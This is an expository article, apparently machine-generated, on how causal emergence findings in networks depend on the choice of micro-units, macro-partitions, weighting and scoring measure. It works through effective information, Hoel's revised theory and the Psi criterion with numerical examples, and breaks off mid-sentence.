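# How causal emergence findings in networks depend on the choice of micro-units and macro-partitions

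## What a causal emergence finding is, and the choices behind it

Causal emergence is a proposed property that a system has if a coarse description of it has stronger cause-effect relations than a fine description, as measured by some numerical score. For example, people can describe a brain coarsely as regions or finely as neurons, and a computer coarsely as an operating system or finely as logic gates.

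Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) argued in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* that coarse descriptions can be more than handy summaries of fine ones. They built small simulated systems, computed a measure of causal influence for each system at several levels of description, and found cases where a coarse level scored highest. This sounds odd at first, because the fine description determines the coarse one. Anyone who knows what every neuron is doing can work out what every region is doing, but not the other way round.

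*Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) lists cellular automata, brain scans and gene regulatory networks among the applications in which researchers have since looked for the effect. Each finding is based on comparing two numbers, and both depend on choices the analyst makes before calculating them, above all what to treat as a basic part of the system and what to group together.

### States, interventions and the transition matrix

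The theory is easiest to follow for a system that has a finite number of states and, at each time step, either changes state or stays in the same one. Such a system often has parts. A micro-unit is whatever the analyst treats as a basic part, and a microstate is one complete configuration of all the micro-units. Ten neurons that can each be firing or silent have 2^10 = 1,024 microstates.

A transition matrix is a table with one row for each present state. Each row lists the probabilities of the possible next states, which add up to 1. If the next state depends only on the present one, the system is called a Markov chain, and the matrix fully describes how it changes from one state to the next.

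Because the theory concerns causes, the analyst sets the system into each state in turn, equally often, and looks at what follows. Left alone, the system may visit some states constantly and others never, so a record of its behaviour would mix up how often it visits each state with its mechanism. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this kind of intervention as do(x). The logic is that of a randomised trial, in which the experimenter, not the patient, decides who gets the drug. In the small model systems, nobody has to run the experiment. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, for example, assume that the analyst already knows the whole matrix, so intervening amounts to giving every row the same weight.

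### Effective information and its two ingredients

The original score is effective information, or EI: the mutual information, in bits, between the present state, set at random with equal probabilities, and the next state. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log2(p), which is 0 for a certain outcome, 1 bit for a fair coin and log2(n) bits for n equally likely outcomes. In these terms EI has a simple form, the one that Klein and Hoel (2019), in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, use for networks:

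EI = (entropy of the average row) − (average entropy of the rows)

The average row gives the probability of each next state when the starting state is unknown. The second term is the uncertainty about the next state that remains when the starting state is known.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel 2016, published in *Entropy* in 2017) gives three four-state chains that show the range of EI. If each state leads with certainty to a different next state, EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. If every state leads to all four with equal probability, EI is 0. In the third chain, two states each lead to states 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and the other two always lead to state 4. The average row is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2), which has an entropy of 1.79 bits, and the average entropy of the individual rows is 0.79 bits. EI is the difference, 1 bit.

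That middle chain falls short of 2 bits for two reasons. Some of its moves are random, and some of its states share their destinations. Two coefficients, each between 0 and 1, separate these faults in a system of n states:

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log2(n)

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row) / log2(n)

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single possible successor. Degeneracy is 1 when all states lead to the same successor, so that the outcome says nothing about where the system came from. The middle chain has a determinism of 0.60 and a degeneracy of 0.10. The difference between the two, here 0.50, is the effectiveness of the system, and subtracting one formula from the other shows how it relates to EI:

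EI = effectiveness × log2(n)

At a given effectiveness, the factor log2(n) gives systems with more states a higher EI. A light switch that perfectly controls a bulb and a 256-step dial that perfectly controls a dimmable bulb both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has 1 bit of EI and the dial has 8. The two versions of the theory differ on whether a score should count size in this way.

### From a fine matrix to a coarse one

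To move to a coarser description, the analyst divides the microstates into groups and treats each group as a single state, a macrostate. The division is a macro-partition. The new system needs a transition matrix of its own, and the standard recipe has two steps. Add up the probabilities of landing anywhere in the destination group, since any member will do. Then average the result over the members of the starting group, since setting the system "to the group" means setting it to each member equally often. For a starting group A and a destination group B, with T(i, j) as the fine probability of moving from i to j:

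P(A to B) = (1 / number of members of A) × Σ over i in A, Σ over j in B, of T(i, j)

The coarse-graining map is the full rule for getting from the fine description to the coarse one, including the partition and the weighting of group members.

Hoel's standard illustration is a chain of eight states. States 1 to 7 move at random among themselves, each with probability 1/7, and state 8 always stays where it is. The average row gives every state a probability of 1/8, so its entropy is 3 bits. Seven of the eight rows have an entropy of log2(7) = 2.81 bits and the eighth has none. Therefore

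EI = 3 − (7/8) × log2(7) = 0.54 bits

Grouping states 1 to 7 together and leaving state 8 by itself gives a coarse system with two states. Any of the first seven states leads to one of those seven with probability 1, and state 8 always leads back to itself, so the coarse system has an EI of 1 bit. That is a gain of 0.46 bits over the original eight states. (The 2017 paper prints 0.55 for the original EI and 0.45 for the gain, a small rounding error.) Hoel searched all the possible groupings and found that this one has the highest EI, while some of the others have a much lower one.

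The same partition also raises EI when the seven states behave differently from one another. Hoel gives a version in which each state has its own irregular pattern of moves within the group. The fine EI is then 0.81 bits, and the partition still yields 1 bit.

### Where the gain comes from

Coarse-graining always shrinks log2(n), so EI can rise only if effectiveness grows by a larger factor. In the eight-state chain, log2(n) falls from 3 to 1, while effectiveness rises more than fivefold. That rise comes entirely from removing noise, because which of the seven states comes next is random and the coarse description doesn't distinguish between them. Removing overlap, where several states lead to the same successor, can also raise effectiveness. The 2013 paper contains a network of six AND gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network is deterministic, but many microstates share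 a successor, and merging states in the right way leaves eight macrostates with a different successor each.

| System and description | States | log2(n) | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state chain, fine | 8 | 3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Eight-state chain, coarse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND gates, fine | 64 | 6 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 2.43 |
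| AND gates, coarse | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

By a basic theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information to it, and grouping states is a kind of processing. How can the coarse matrix carry more information than the fine one, when it is computed from the fine one by adding and averaging?

The whole gain of 0.46 bits comes from changing how often the interventions put the system in each group. Setting each of the eight microstates equally often puts the system among the seven wandering microstates seven times out of eight. Setting each of the two macrostates equally often puts it there half the time. In this chain, only the system's group carries over from one step to the next. A seven-to-one choice between groups contains 0.54 bits, which is exactly the fine EI, and an even choice contains 1 bit, which is the coarse EI.

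This is the main argument of Hoel's 2017 paper. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that a noisy channel has a capacity, the most information it can carry per use, and that a sender reaches it by choosing well how often to use each input. Hoel treats a system's mechanism as a channel from interventions to effects, and a coarse description as a code for it. In a similar four-state chain, where three states jump randomly among themselves and the fourth stays put, a sender who uses all four states as separate symbols attempts 2 bits per step and gets 0.81 through, with many errors. A sender who uses only the two groups sends 1 bit per step without errors. Leaving states out can also raise EI. If six of eight states jump completely at random and two stay put, EI is 0.63 bits, and dropping the six random states from the model raises it to 1 bit.

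By the same argument, no grouping can raise EI when the matrix is symmetric, meaning that its rows are reorderings of one another and so are its columns. In that case, weighting the microstates equally already achieves the capacity.

Hoel acknowledges in the 2026 paper that critics have objected to the equal weighting, and the objection has force for gains in EI. If something in nature pushed the eight-state chain into each microstate equally often, the coarse description would carry 0.54 bits, the same as the fine one. Hoel's defence is that a causal question is asked at a particular scale. Someone testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" and does not weight each position by the number of atomic arrangements that realise it. That is sensible for a light switch, but it means the gain depends on how the question is asked as well as on the system.

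### Two versions of the theory

In the 2013 and 2017 version, the analyst computes EI for every coarse description and picks the one with the highest value. If its EI is higher than the fine description's, the difference in bits is the amount of causal emergence, and that scale counts as the system's only causal scale.

Hoel (2025) replaced this scheme in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, and the journal *Patterns* published the revised theory in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*. The new score is effectiveness without the factor log2(n), and is called CP, for "causal primitives". The analyst starts from the microstates, merges them along a path of ever coarser partitions, and records how much effectiveness rises at each step. Causal emergence is the sum of these gains. One of the paper's examples has eight states, four of which behave identically. Effectiveness rises from about two-thirds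 to 1 by the time those four have merged, and further merging adds nothing.

Many paths lead from the micro-scale to coarser partitions, so using a single path means choosing one. Jansma and Hoel removed this choice by considering all the paths at once. They credit a partition only with the amount by which its effectiveness exceeds the highest value among all the finer partitions that lead to it.

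The two versions can give different results for the same matrix. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no causal emergence under the earlier version, and none was possible because the matrix is symmetric. Effectiveness rises from one-third to 1, so there is a great deal of causal emergence under the later version. Hoel uses a two-group system of this kind to argue that EI misses real cases.

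Hoel also argues that the later version does not depend on equal weighting, and the chain with seven wanderers is an example. With the seven-to-one weighting kept at both scales, effectiveness still rises from 0.18 to 0.54. But the information is 0.54 bits at both scales, and effectiveness rises only because that amount is divided by 1 bit instead of 3. This counts as a gain if a good description should be efficient for its size, but not if the coarse description should carry more information.

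### What the analyst decides

The choice of micro-units probably has the widest effect, because everything else starts from it. The units determine the list of microstates, and EI gives each one equal weight. Hoel's general form of the eight-state chain has n − 1 wandering states and one fixed state. The coarse EI is 1 bit whatever n is, while the fine EI falls towards zero as n grows; with 100 states it is 0.08 bits. An analyst who described the same wandering with 99 states instead of seven would therefore report a gain of 0.92 bits instead of 0.46. In a simulated chain, the modeller stipulates the states. In a brain, the units could be neurons or small columns of tissue. In an artificial neural network, the unit could be a single neuron, a whole layer, a direction in the space of the network's activity, or an attention head (one of the parallel components with which many language models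 relate words to each other). Some tests include the micro-units in their definition. The Psi criterion, for example, tests whether a coarse variable predicts its own future better than the micro-units do when their separate predictions are added up.

The macro-partition should matter just as much, because most partitions group unrelated states. Partitions must also follow certain rules. When Hoel groups units, for instance, swapping the states of two units in the same group must not change the macrostate. Papers differ on whether a partition must be consistent, meaning that the coarse system changes as one would expect from the fine one. Hoel discards inconsistent partitions in the 2026 paper, while Jansma and Hoel keep them.

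How to weight the members of a group is a choice that is easier to overlook. The recipe above weights them equally. Klein and Hoel also define versions that weight each member by the strength of its incoming connections, or by the share of time the system spends there in the long run. If all the members of a group have the same chances of moving to each of the other groups, the weighting doesn't change the result. The more those chances differ between members, the more the weighting can change it.

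A causal emergence finding also depends on the score used. EI and effectiveness treat size differently, and this difference alone can make one show a gain where the other shows none. Many other measures could be used. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) examined more than a dozen measures of causation from several fields.

Finally, the analyst has to search for the partition with the highest score. A computer can check all 4,140 partitions of eight states, but the number grows faster than exponentially, so larger networks require a shortcut, such as repeatedly merging whichever pair of states raises the score most. A shortcut can miss the best partition, which makes the reported gain too small. The reported gain can also be too large, because the best score out of thousands may be high by luck. Hoel observes that allowing more kinds of grouping or omission can only raise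 the maximum. To judge whether a high score reflects structure or luck, the analyst needs to run the same search on a null model, a randomised system without the structure in question.

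## Exact comparison of every partition in small systems

When a system has only a few states, a computer can score every partition, so a disappointing result can't be due to the search missing a better one. Any change in the result must come from the partition, the score or the rule for comparing partitions.

### Counting the groupings

The nth Bell number is the number of ways to divide n things into groups. It is 5 for three things, 15 for four, 52 for five, 203 for six, 877 for seven, 4,140 for eight and about 10.5 billion for sixteen. A network of four on/off neurons has sixteen microstates, so checking every partition of them is already impractical.

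Many analysts group units instead, which leaves fewer options but requires deciding which units belong together and then which joint states of a group count as the same. A pair of on/off units has four joint states, which can be sorted into two classes in 7 ways. A triple has eight joint states, which can be sorted into two classes in 127 ways.

PyPhi's *Emergence (coarse-graining and blackboxing)*, a manual page for software that implements integrated information theory (a theory of consciousness), works through a network of four noisy units. The software allows a group's coarse state to depend on how many of its units are on, but not on which ones. This leaves 3 possible maps from unit states to coarse states for a pair of units, and 7 for a triple. An older page, PyPhi's *Emergence (Macro/Micro)*, lists the 7 maps for a triple and all 14 ways of grouping the four units. Together, the groupings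 and their maps give 88 combinations. If coarse states could also depend on which units are on, there would be 33,464, even with only two coarse states per group.

PyPhi scores each candidate by integrated information, or Φ, which is roughly how much of a system's causal structure would be lost by cutting it into parts. With all four units off, the fine network has a Φ of 0.114. The best candidate groups the units into two pairs and counts a pair as "on" only if both its units are on, which raises Φ to 0.597. The older edition of the manual gives the same fine value and the same best grouping, but reports a Φ of 0.869 for that grouping.

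This network also shows how much depends on the second decision. The matrices in the manual fit a simple rule: a unit turns on for certain if both units of the other pair are on, and otherwise with probability 0.3. From that rule one can work out EI for the fine network, which is 1.15 bits, and for the two pairs under each of the three permitted maps:

| When a pair counts as "on" | EI (bits) | Change from the fine network |
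|---|---|---|
| Both units are on | 1.55 | +0.40 |
| Exactly one unit is on | 0.07 | −1.07 |
| At least one unit is on | 0.04 | −1.11 |

All three rows group the same units but use different maps. Each unit responds to whether both members of the other pair are on, and only the first map keeps that distinction. Because the result depends on the map, a report that names only the groups is incomplete.

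PyPhi also rejects some candidates before scoring them. One of these groups three units into a coarse unit that is on only when all three are on, and keeps the fourth as its own coarse unit. When both coarse units are off, their probabilities of turning on are 0.036 and 0.4. If they turned on independently, the probability of both turning on would be 0.0144, but in the coarse matrix it is 0.0198. PyPhi rejects the candidate because integrated information theory requires units to respond independently to the previous state. EI can be calculated without this requirement and is 0.90 bits for this candidate. This is below the fine value, so maximizing EI would not have selected it either.

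The list of candidates grows again if the analyst may use blackboxing, which represents each group by its output unit and hides the other units instead of averaging over them. The search function described in PyPhi's *macro* can try every blackboxing and every coarse-graining, over several lengths of time step. In the manual's example, six units become two boxes of three, observed over two time steps, and Φ rises from 0.215 to 0.639.

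### Every partition of the eight-state chain

The eight-state chain, with seven states that lead to one another and a fixed state 8, is simple enough that every partition can be checked by hand. Hoel found the best partition, and the other 4,139 show how far an analyst's choice can be from the best one and still produce a gain.

Take any partition that leaves state 8 by itself and divides the seven wanderers into k − 1 groups of whatever sizes, making k macrostates in all. Every group of wanderers has the same row in the coarse matrix, because every wanderer picks its next state at random from the same seven. Let R be the entropy of that row. State 8 has a row with no entropy, so

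average entropy of the rows = ((k − 1)/k) × R

The average row puts probability 1/k on state 8 and spreads the rest over the wandering groups in the usual proportions. Its entropy is

entropy of the average row = h(1/k) + ((k − 1)/k) × R

where h(p) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. EI is the difference between the two lines. The terms with R cancel, leaving

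EI = h(1/k)

The result depends only on the number of macrostates, not on the groups' sizes or which wanderers they contain.

| Macrostates (k) | Partitions that keep state 8 alone | EI (bits) | Gain (bits) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (fine) | 1 | 0.54 | | 0.18 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 140 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 350 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 301 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
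| 3 | 63 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |

All 876 coarser partitions in this family show a gain. Someone who knew only that state 8 was special could group the other states arbitrarily and still report causal emergence, though perhaps a tenth as much as the best partition gives.

Moving state 7 into the group with state 8 gives the groups {1 to 6} and {7, 8}. The system now moves from the first group to the second with probability 1/7. State 7 returns to the first group with probability 6/7 and state 8 never does, so the average probability of moving from the second group to the first is 3/7. The two rows have entropies of 0.59 and 0.99 bits, which average 0.79. The average row is (9/14, 5/14), with an entropy of 0.94 bits. EI is the difference, 0.15 bits, so moving one state changes a gain of 0.46 bits into a loss of 0.39.

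That is the highest EI any partition reaches when state 8 shares its group with wanderers. If the group includes m wanderers, the same cancellation as before means that the current group gives information only about whether the next step lands in state 8's group. The chance of landing there is m/7 from any other group and (m² + 7)/(7(m + 1)) from state 8's own group. With one wanderer, the two chances are 1/7 and 4/7, which are easy to tell apart. With three, they are 3/7 and 4/7, and EI is at most about 0.01 bits. With six, EI is below 0.001 bits.

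Of the 4,139 coarser partitions, the 876 that isolate state 8 all gain and the other 3,263 all lose. Effectiveness divides them in the same way, except for the partition that puts every state in one group, for which it is undefined. Regrouping a single state can therefore reverse the result, if it puts state 8 in a group with another state. An analyst who tests a finding by trying similar partitions could find it robust or fragile, depending on whether any of those partitions make that change.

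### Which partitions deserve the credit

Most of the 876 partitions that are more effective than the fine description make only some of the groupings in the best one, so it seems odd to count each as a separate discovery. Jansma and Hoel's rule avoids this by crediting a partition only with the effectiveness it adds to the best of the finer partitions below it.

Partitions of the same size can differ widely in effectiveness. In a six-state system with an effectiveness of 0.63, grouping the states into three suitable pairs raises it to 0.84. Another partition into three groups lowers it to 0.13, mainly because it mixes states that behave differently, which makes the coarse transitions noisy. Reducing the system from six states to three clearly does not explain the gain.

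Under the crediting rule, a partition counts as contributing only if its credit is positive. The finest description keeps its whole score because no other description lies below it.

In Jansma and Hoel's five-state example, one state feeds into the rest, two states form a cycle and two are sinks, which the system does not leave. Five of the 52 partitions contribute. The one with the largest credit groups the states into source, cycle and sinks, as a person would probably do by eye. This is some evidence that the rule tracks real structure, although Jansma and Hoel designed the system to have that structure.

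Jansma and Hoel also built systems in which one coarse partition accounts for the whole gain in effectiveness. These systems consist of cycles in which each state stays the same with probability 0.2 and moves to the next with probability 0.8. With two separate four-state cycles, the effectiveness of the eight states is 0.76. Merging one cycle into a single state and leaving the other alone lowers it to 0.75, and it rises to 1 only when both cycles are merged, each into its own state. Jansma and Hoel report the same outcome in smaller systems, where only one coarse scale contributes out of 877 possible scales.

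With one cycle of three states and one of four, however, merging the three-state cycle alone raises effectiveness from 0.743 to 0.751. A second partition is then credited with a small contribution, unless the analyst sets the minimum contribution above that amount.

The eight-state chain is at the opposite extreme. Each merger of wanderers raises effectiveness a little, so all 876 coarser partitions that isolate state 8 contribute something. Two systems with the same number of states can therefore have one contributing coarse partition or 876. The chain has so many because its wanderers are interchangeable and there is no natural order in which to merge them, so counting contributing partitions would make the chain look far richer than it is.

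### Why a single path is not enough

In Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the single path ends at the partition with the highest effectiveness or, if several tie, the one among them with the most states. The analyst takes the longest path from the fine description to that endpoint through partitions that are consistent with the fine dynamics.

This determines the total gain, because the steps add up to the difference between the two ends whatever lies between them. It doesn't determine which scales get the credit. Consider the system with two blocks of four states in which each state moves at random within its own block. The endpoint is the partition into two blocks, and 6,480 different paths lead to it, all of them six steps long and all passing through consistent partitions. Here are two of them:

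| Mergers so far | Effectiveness, alternating between the blocks | Effectiveness, finishing one block first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.418 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

Both paths gain 0.667 in total. Every step on the first path raises effectiveness. On the second path, the third merger lowers it, because one block is then a single state while another still has four, and this imbalance makes the outcome less informative.

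Hoel uses the term emergent complexity for a measure of how evenly the gains are spread over the steps. Its formula takes the logarithm of each step's share of the total, so it is undefined when a share is negative. The measure can therefore be calculated for the first path but not the second, even though both paths belong to the same system, share an endpoint and satisfy the rule of taking the longest path.

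Hoel acknowledges this limitation, and the later crediting rule removes it. The partition that merges one block and leaves the other intact has an effectiveness of 0.311, which is lower than that of several finer partitions below it, so it gets no credit however it is reached. However, the credits no longer add up to a meaningful total under this rule. Jansma and Hoel say they generally do not sum to 1, the highest possible effectiveness.

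Checking every partition also limits the rule to tiny systems. The full check was used only for systems of up to eight states, and grown networks of 40 states required sampling paths instead. Checking partitions for consistency reportedly made no significant difference.

### When the score changes the verdict

EI and effectiveness agree about every partition in the eight-state chain, but they can disagree in other systems. The six-state example is a clear case, although Jansma and Hoel don't present it that way. The good partition raises effectiveness from 0.63 to 0.84 but lowers EI by 0.30 bits, from 0.63 × log2(6) = 1.63 bits to 0.84 × log2(3) = 1.33 bits.

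The system of two blocks shows where such disagreements come from. Divide one block into a groups and the other into b groups. All that passes from one step to the next is which block the system is in, so

EI = h(a/(a + b))

EI is 1 bit when a equals b and less otherwise, so no partition can have higher EI than the fine description. Effectiveness is EI divided by log2(a + b), so it can rise while EI stays at 1 bit.

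Hoel followed this system as its states gradually became distinguishable. In 50 small steps, the simulation took probability from each state's moves to other states in the same block and added it to the state's chance of staying where it was. By the end, every state stayed where it was. The partition into two blocks was the same throughout.

Halfway through, each state stays put with probability 0.625. The fine EI has risen to 1.45 bits, while the coarse EI is still 1 bit, so coarse-graining lowers EI by 0.45 bits but still raises effectiveness by 0.52. By the end, the fine description has an EI of 3 bits and an effectiveness of 1, so coarse-graining lowers EI by 2 bits and no longer raises effectiveness.

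Hoel uses this system to argue that EI misses real cases of causal emergence. The gain in effectiveness does shrink as the blocks become less important, but this isn't a fault in EI. Halfway through that change, tracking only the blocks loses almost half a bit of information per step about what happens next.

### Ties

A complete search can also find several partitions tied for the highest EI. In the system of two blocks, EI reaches its maximum of 1 bit whenever both blocks have the same number of groups. This is true of 87 partitions: the fine description, 36 with six groups, 49 with four, and the two blocks themselves. The earlier version of the theory allows only one causal scale, but it doesn't determine which of these partitions that is.

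Effectiveness picks out the two blocks in that system but produces ties elsewhere. Suppose four of eight states move at random among themselves and the other four each stay put. Effectiveness reaches 1 when the first four states are merged into one group, and it stays at 1 after any further merger that leaves at least two groups, so 51 partitions tie. Hoel's preference for the most states selects the partition with five. EI selects it too, because EI increases with the number of states when effectiveness is equal. The crediting rule also selects it, without a separate tie-breaker, because a coarser partition that only equals a finer one adds nothing.

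Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, list non-unique optima among the weaknesses of maximising EI. They also note that different groupings can give completely different amounts of causal emergence, and they propose a measure that requires no grouping. Ties between partitions don't affect whether a gain exists, but they are a problem for a finding that a system has a particular natural scale, because the tie-breaking rule then determines which partition is selected.

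### A dozen measures, one grouping

In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) compared about a dozen measures of causation. Several were the same formula under different names. For instance, three measures that Judea Pearl defined reduce, under certain assumptions, to ones associated with Ellery Eells, David Lewis and Patricia Cheng. Nearly all the measures combine how reliably a cause produces its effect with how rarely the effect occurs without it.

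The test system has sixteen states, eight on each side, and always jumps from one side to the other. Comolatti and Hoel varied how random the jumps were and how many states shared a most likely destination. They also varied the weighting of interventions, using equal weights, the system's natural frequencies, or only states close to the present one. They examined a strong transition, a weak transition and the average over all transitions. Every measure showed a gain in at least some of these conditions, and the gains were larger when the fine system was noisier.

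They always partitioned the system into its two sides, and it alternates between them with certainty. The coarse description therefore has a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0 by construction, however noisy the fine description becomes. A measure that gives higher scores to reliable and distinctive causes will tend to score the coarse description higher. The comparison is good evidence that the measures respond to noise in similar ways, but little evidence of how often a partition would show a gain in a system that wasn't built around it.

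EI was the most conservative of the measures because it can't show a gain in the even system. Equal weights put the fine system on each side half the time, and the present side can always be inferred from the next one, so the fine EI can't fall below 1 bit, which is the coarse EI. Comolatti and Hoel also tried a lopsided system with thirteen states on one side and three on the other. There, equal weights put the fine system on the small side only 3 times in 16, and its EI can fall to 0.70 bits while the coarse EI stays at 1. As in the eight-state chain, the gain comes from changing how often the interventions select each group. *Consilience in Causation*, the published version of the study, reports gains for all but one measure in the even system and for every measure in the lopsided one.

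Comolatti and Hoel found that each measure shows a gain somewhere, but two measures can still disagree about the same partition of a system, as EI and effectiveness do for the two blocks. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, therefore overstate the result when they summarise the work as showing that causal emergence does not depend on the choice of measure.

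The published version adds a network of noisy NAND gates, which output 0 only if all their inputs are 1. For the two-gate case, Comolatti and Hoel again chose a single grouping in advance, which separates "both on" from the other three joint states. This network is small enough to try all 7 ways of sorting its four joint states into two classes. With the noise switched off, "both on" leads to "both off", and every other state leads to "both on". The fine EI is 0.81 bits. Only the chosen grouping shows a gain, with an EI of 1 bit. Separating "both off" from the rest gives 0.19 bits, the two groupings based on the state of just one gate give 0.31 each, and the remaining three give 0.

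## Mathematical analysis of the choice of micro-units

An analyst has to choose the micro-units before grouping them, and most systems allow more than one choice. For example, an analyst could describe two switches by the position of each, or by the position of the first and whether the second matches it. Both descriptions specify the exact state of the pair, so neither is coarser. Some scores are the same for both descriptions, while others change completely.

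### Describing the same states with different units

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system of bits whose parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) tends to persist, while everything else about the state is random. In the simplest version, there are two bits and the parity always persists. If the bits match, the next state is 00 or 11 with equal probability, and if they differ, it is 01 or 10, also with equal probability.

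Each row of the transition matrix has an entropy of 1 bit and the average row has an entropy of 2 bits, so EI is 1 bit and effectiveness is 0.5. If the units are instead the first bit and the parity (0 if the two bits match, 1 if they differ), states 00 and 01 keep their names, while 10 and 11 swap. Renaming states reorders the rows and columns of the matrix but changes no probabilities, so EI and effectiveness stay the same. This holds for any one-to-one relabelling of any system's states.

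The units can still affect an EI finding, because many searches group units instead of arbitrary states. Suppose a group's coarse state may depend only on how many of its units are on, as in PyPhi. With the two bits as units, this rule allows the partition into "match" and "differ", which raises effectiveness from 0.5 to 1. With the first bit and the parity as units, the same partition depends on which unit is on, so the rule excludes it. The best effectiveness the rule still allows is 0.21, so the same search finds only losses.

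### The Psi criterion

The test that Rosas and colleagues propose depends on the units more directly, because it scores each unit separately. Let V be a coarse variable, V' the same variable at a later time, and Xi the present state of unit i. With I standing for mutual information, the criterion is

Ψ = I(V; V') − Σ I(Xi; V')

Rosas and colleagues call V causally emergent if it has information about the system's future that no single unit has. They prove that a positive Psi is sufficient for this. It isn't necessary, so a zero or negative Psi is inconclusive.

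In the two-bit system, let V be the parity. It predicts its own future perfectly, so I(V; V') is 1 bit whatever the units are. The sum is what changes:

| Units | Sum of the units' predictions (bits) | Psi (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First bit, second bit | 0 + 0 | 1 |
| First bit, parity | 0 + 1 | 0 |
| First bit, parity, copy of the parity | 0 + 1 + 1 | −1 |

Neither bit alone carries information about the parity, so when the two bits are the units, the full one bit of predictive information seems to belong to the pair. When the parity is a unit, that unit alone provides this information. If the parity persists at each step only 90% of the time, the three values become 0.53, 0 and −0.53, with the same signs as before. The system and the macro-variable are the same in every row.

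If V is a function of the system's exact state, a one-to-one change of units can similarly eliminate any positive Psi. An analyst can always choose V as one unit and define the others to supply the remaining information needed to recover the exact state. The sum then includes I(V; V'), so Psi can't be positive. A positive result for such a variable therefore depends on the choice of units, which needs its own justification.

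In some systems, there is a good reason to choose particular micro-units. Rosas and colleagues simulated the Game of Life, in which simple local rules switch cells on and off, on a 15-by-15 grid. Small moving patterns called particles collided, and the macro-variable V recorded which types of particle were present. Psi was 0.58. The rules refer only to cells, so cells are the natural micro-units. Treating "particle types present" as a basic unit would remove this result.

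Brain recordings are harder to interpret because an electrode's signal may combine several sources. In the same work, the units were 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain, and V was the macaque's wrist position as decoded from their signals. Psi was 1.275 over 8 milliseconds. Rosas and colleagues raise the problem of combined sources for electrodes on the scalp, and it probably applies to some extent to electrodes on the brain too. A variable that is spread over many electrodes might belong to a single underlying source.

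In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) discuss the objection that the result depends on how one defines the parts. They regard this dependence as a feature, because a theory about wholes and parts should give a different answer when the parts change. They also treat probabilities as descriptions of what an observer knows, and the choice of variables is part of that knowledge. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it means that a positive Psi shows only that the flock is emergent relative to the birds' positions, not that it is emergent without qualification.

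Rosas and colleagues suggest that a system might show a stronger kind of emergence if some emergent variable existed under every reasonable choice of units. The restriction to reasonable choices is essential because an analyst who may treat the entire system as one unit can always make emergence disappear.

### Subtracting shared information too often

Psi falls from 0 to −1 in the parity example for a different reason. The copy adds no information, but Psi subtracts the same bit twice. With ten copies of the parity, Psi would be −9. This matters in practice because large systems often contain many units that carry similar information, such as birds flying in the same direction.

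Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding shared information back in stages. If R is the information about V' that all n units share, Psi subtracts it n times when it should do so once. The first correction is therefore

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × R

Later stages deal with information shared by smaller groups of units. Sas and colleagues measure the information a group shares as the smallest amount that any unit in the group provides by itself. With this measure, the fully corrected score simplifies to how well the coarse variable predicts itself minus how well the single best unit predicts it.

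Full correction gives 1, 0 and 0 for the three sets of units in the parity example. It removes the penalty for the copy, but the result still depends on whether the parity is one of the units. The first stage alone would leave the third value at −1, because the first bit shares no information with the two copies.

Sas and colleagues tested the method on simulated flocks of ten birds and on recordings of six schools of ten fish. In the simulation, an avoidance setting controls how strongly birds steer away from their nearest neighbour. The macro-variable was the centre of mass of the flock or school.

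| System | Psi | Psi after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds, strong avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Without avoidance, the birds circle in a tight group and share a lot of information, so the correction is large. It changes both the sign of Psi and which flock ranks as most emergent. The original Psi is highest at moderate avoidance, but the fully corrected Psi is highest for the tight group and falls as avoidance increases.

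In these tests, Sas and colleagues used the step-to-step change in each bird's distance from the centre of the flock as the unit, rather than the bird's position. This removes some of the shared information before Psi is calculated. For the fish, they used distances from the centre of the environment instead.

The correction also introduces a weakness. Take two independent coins that each keep their state forever, and let V be the state of both. V predicts 2 bits and each coin predicts 1, so Psi is 0, which seems right for two coins that never interact. But the measure of sharing depends only on how much each coin predicts, not what it predicts, so it counts the two separate bits as one shared bit, which raises the corrected score to 1 bit.

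A positive corrected score therefore depends on the chosen measure of sharing, whereas a positive Psi holds for any measure that meets a few basic conditions. Sas and colleagues chose their measure because it is quick to compute and behaves like several alternatives in Gaussian systems, where the variables follow bell curves. For the fish, the correction is nine times a quantity of about 0.11. If part of that 0.11 is separate information about different fish, the corrected value of 0.98 is too high.

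### Parts and wholes under intervention

Another way to avoid subtracting shared information twice is to set the units independently of one another. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, do this by splitting EI into the contributions of single units and a remainder:

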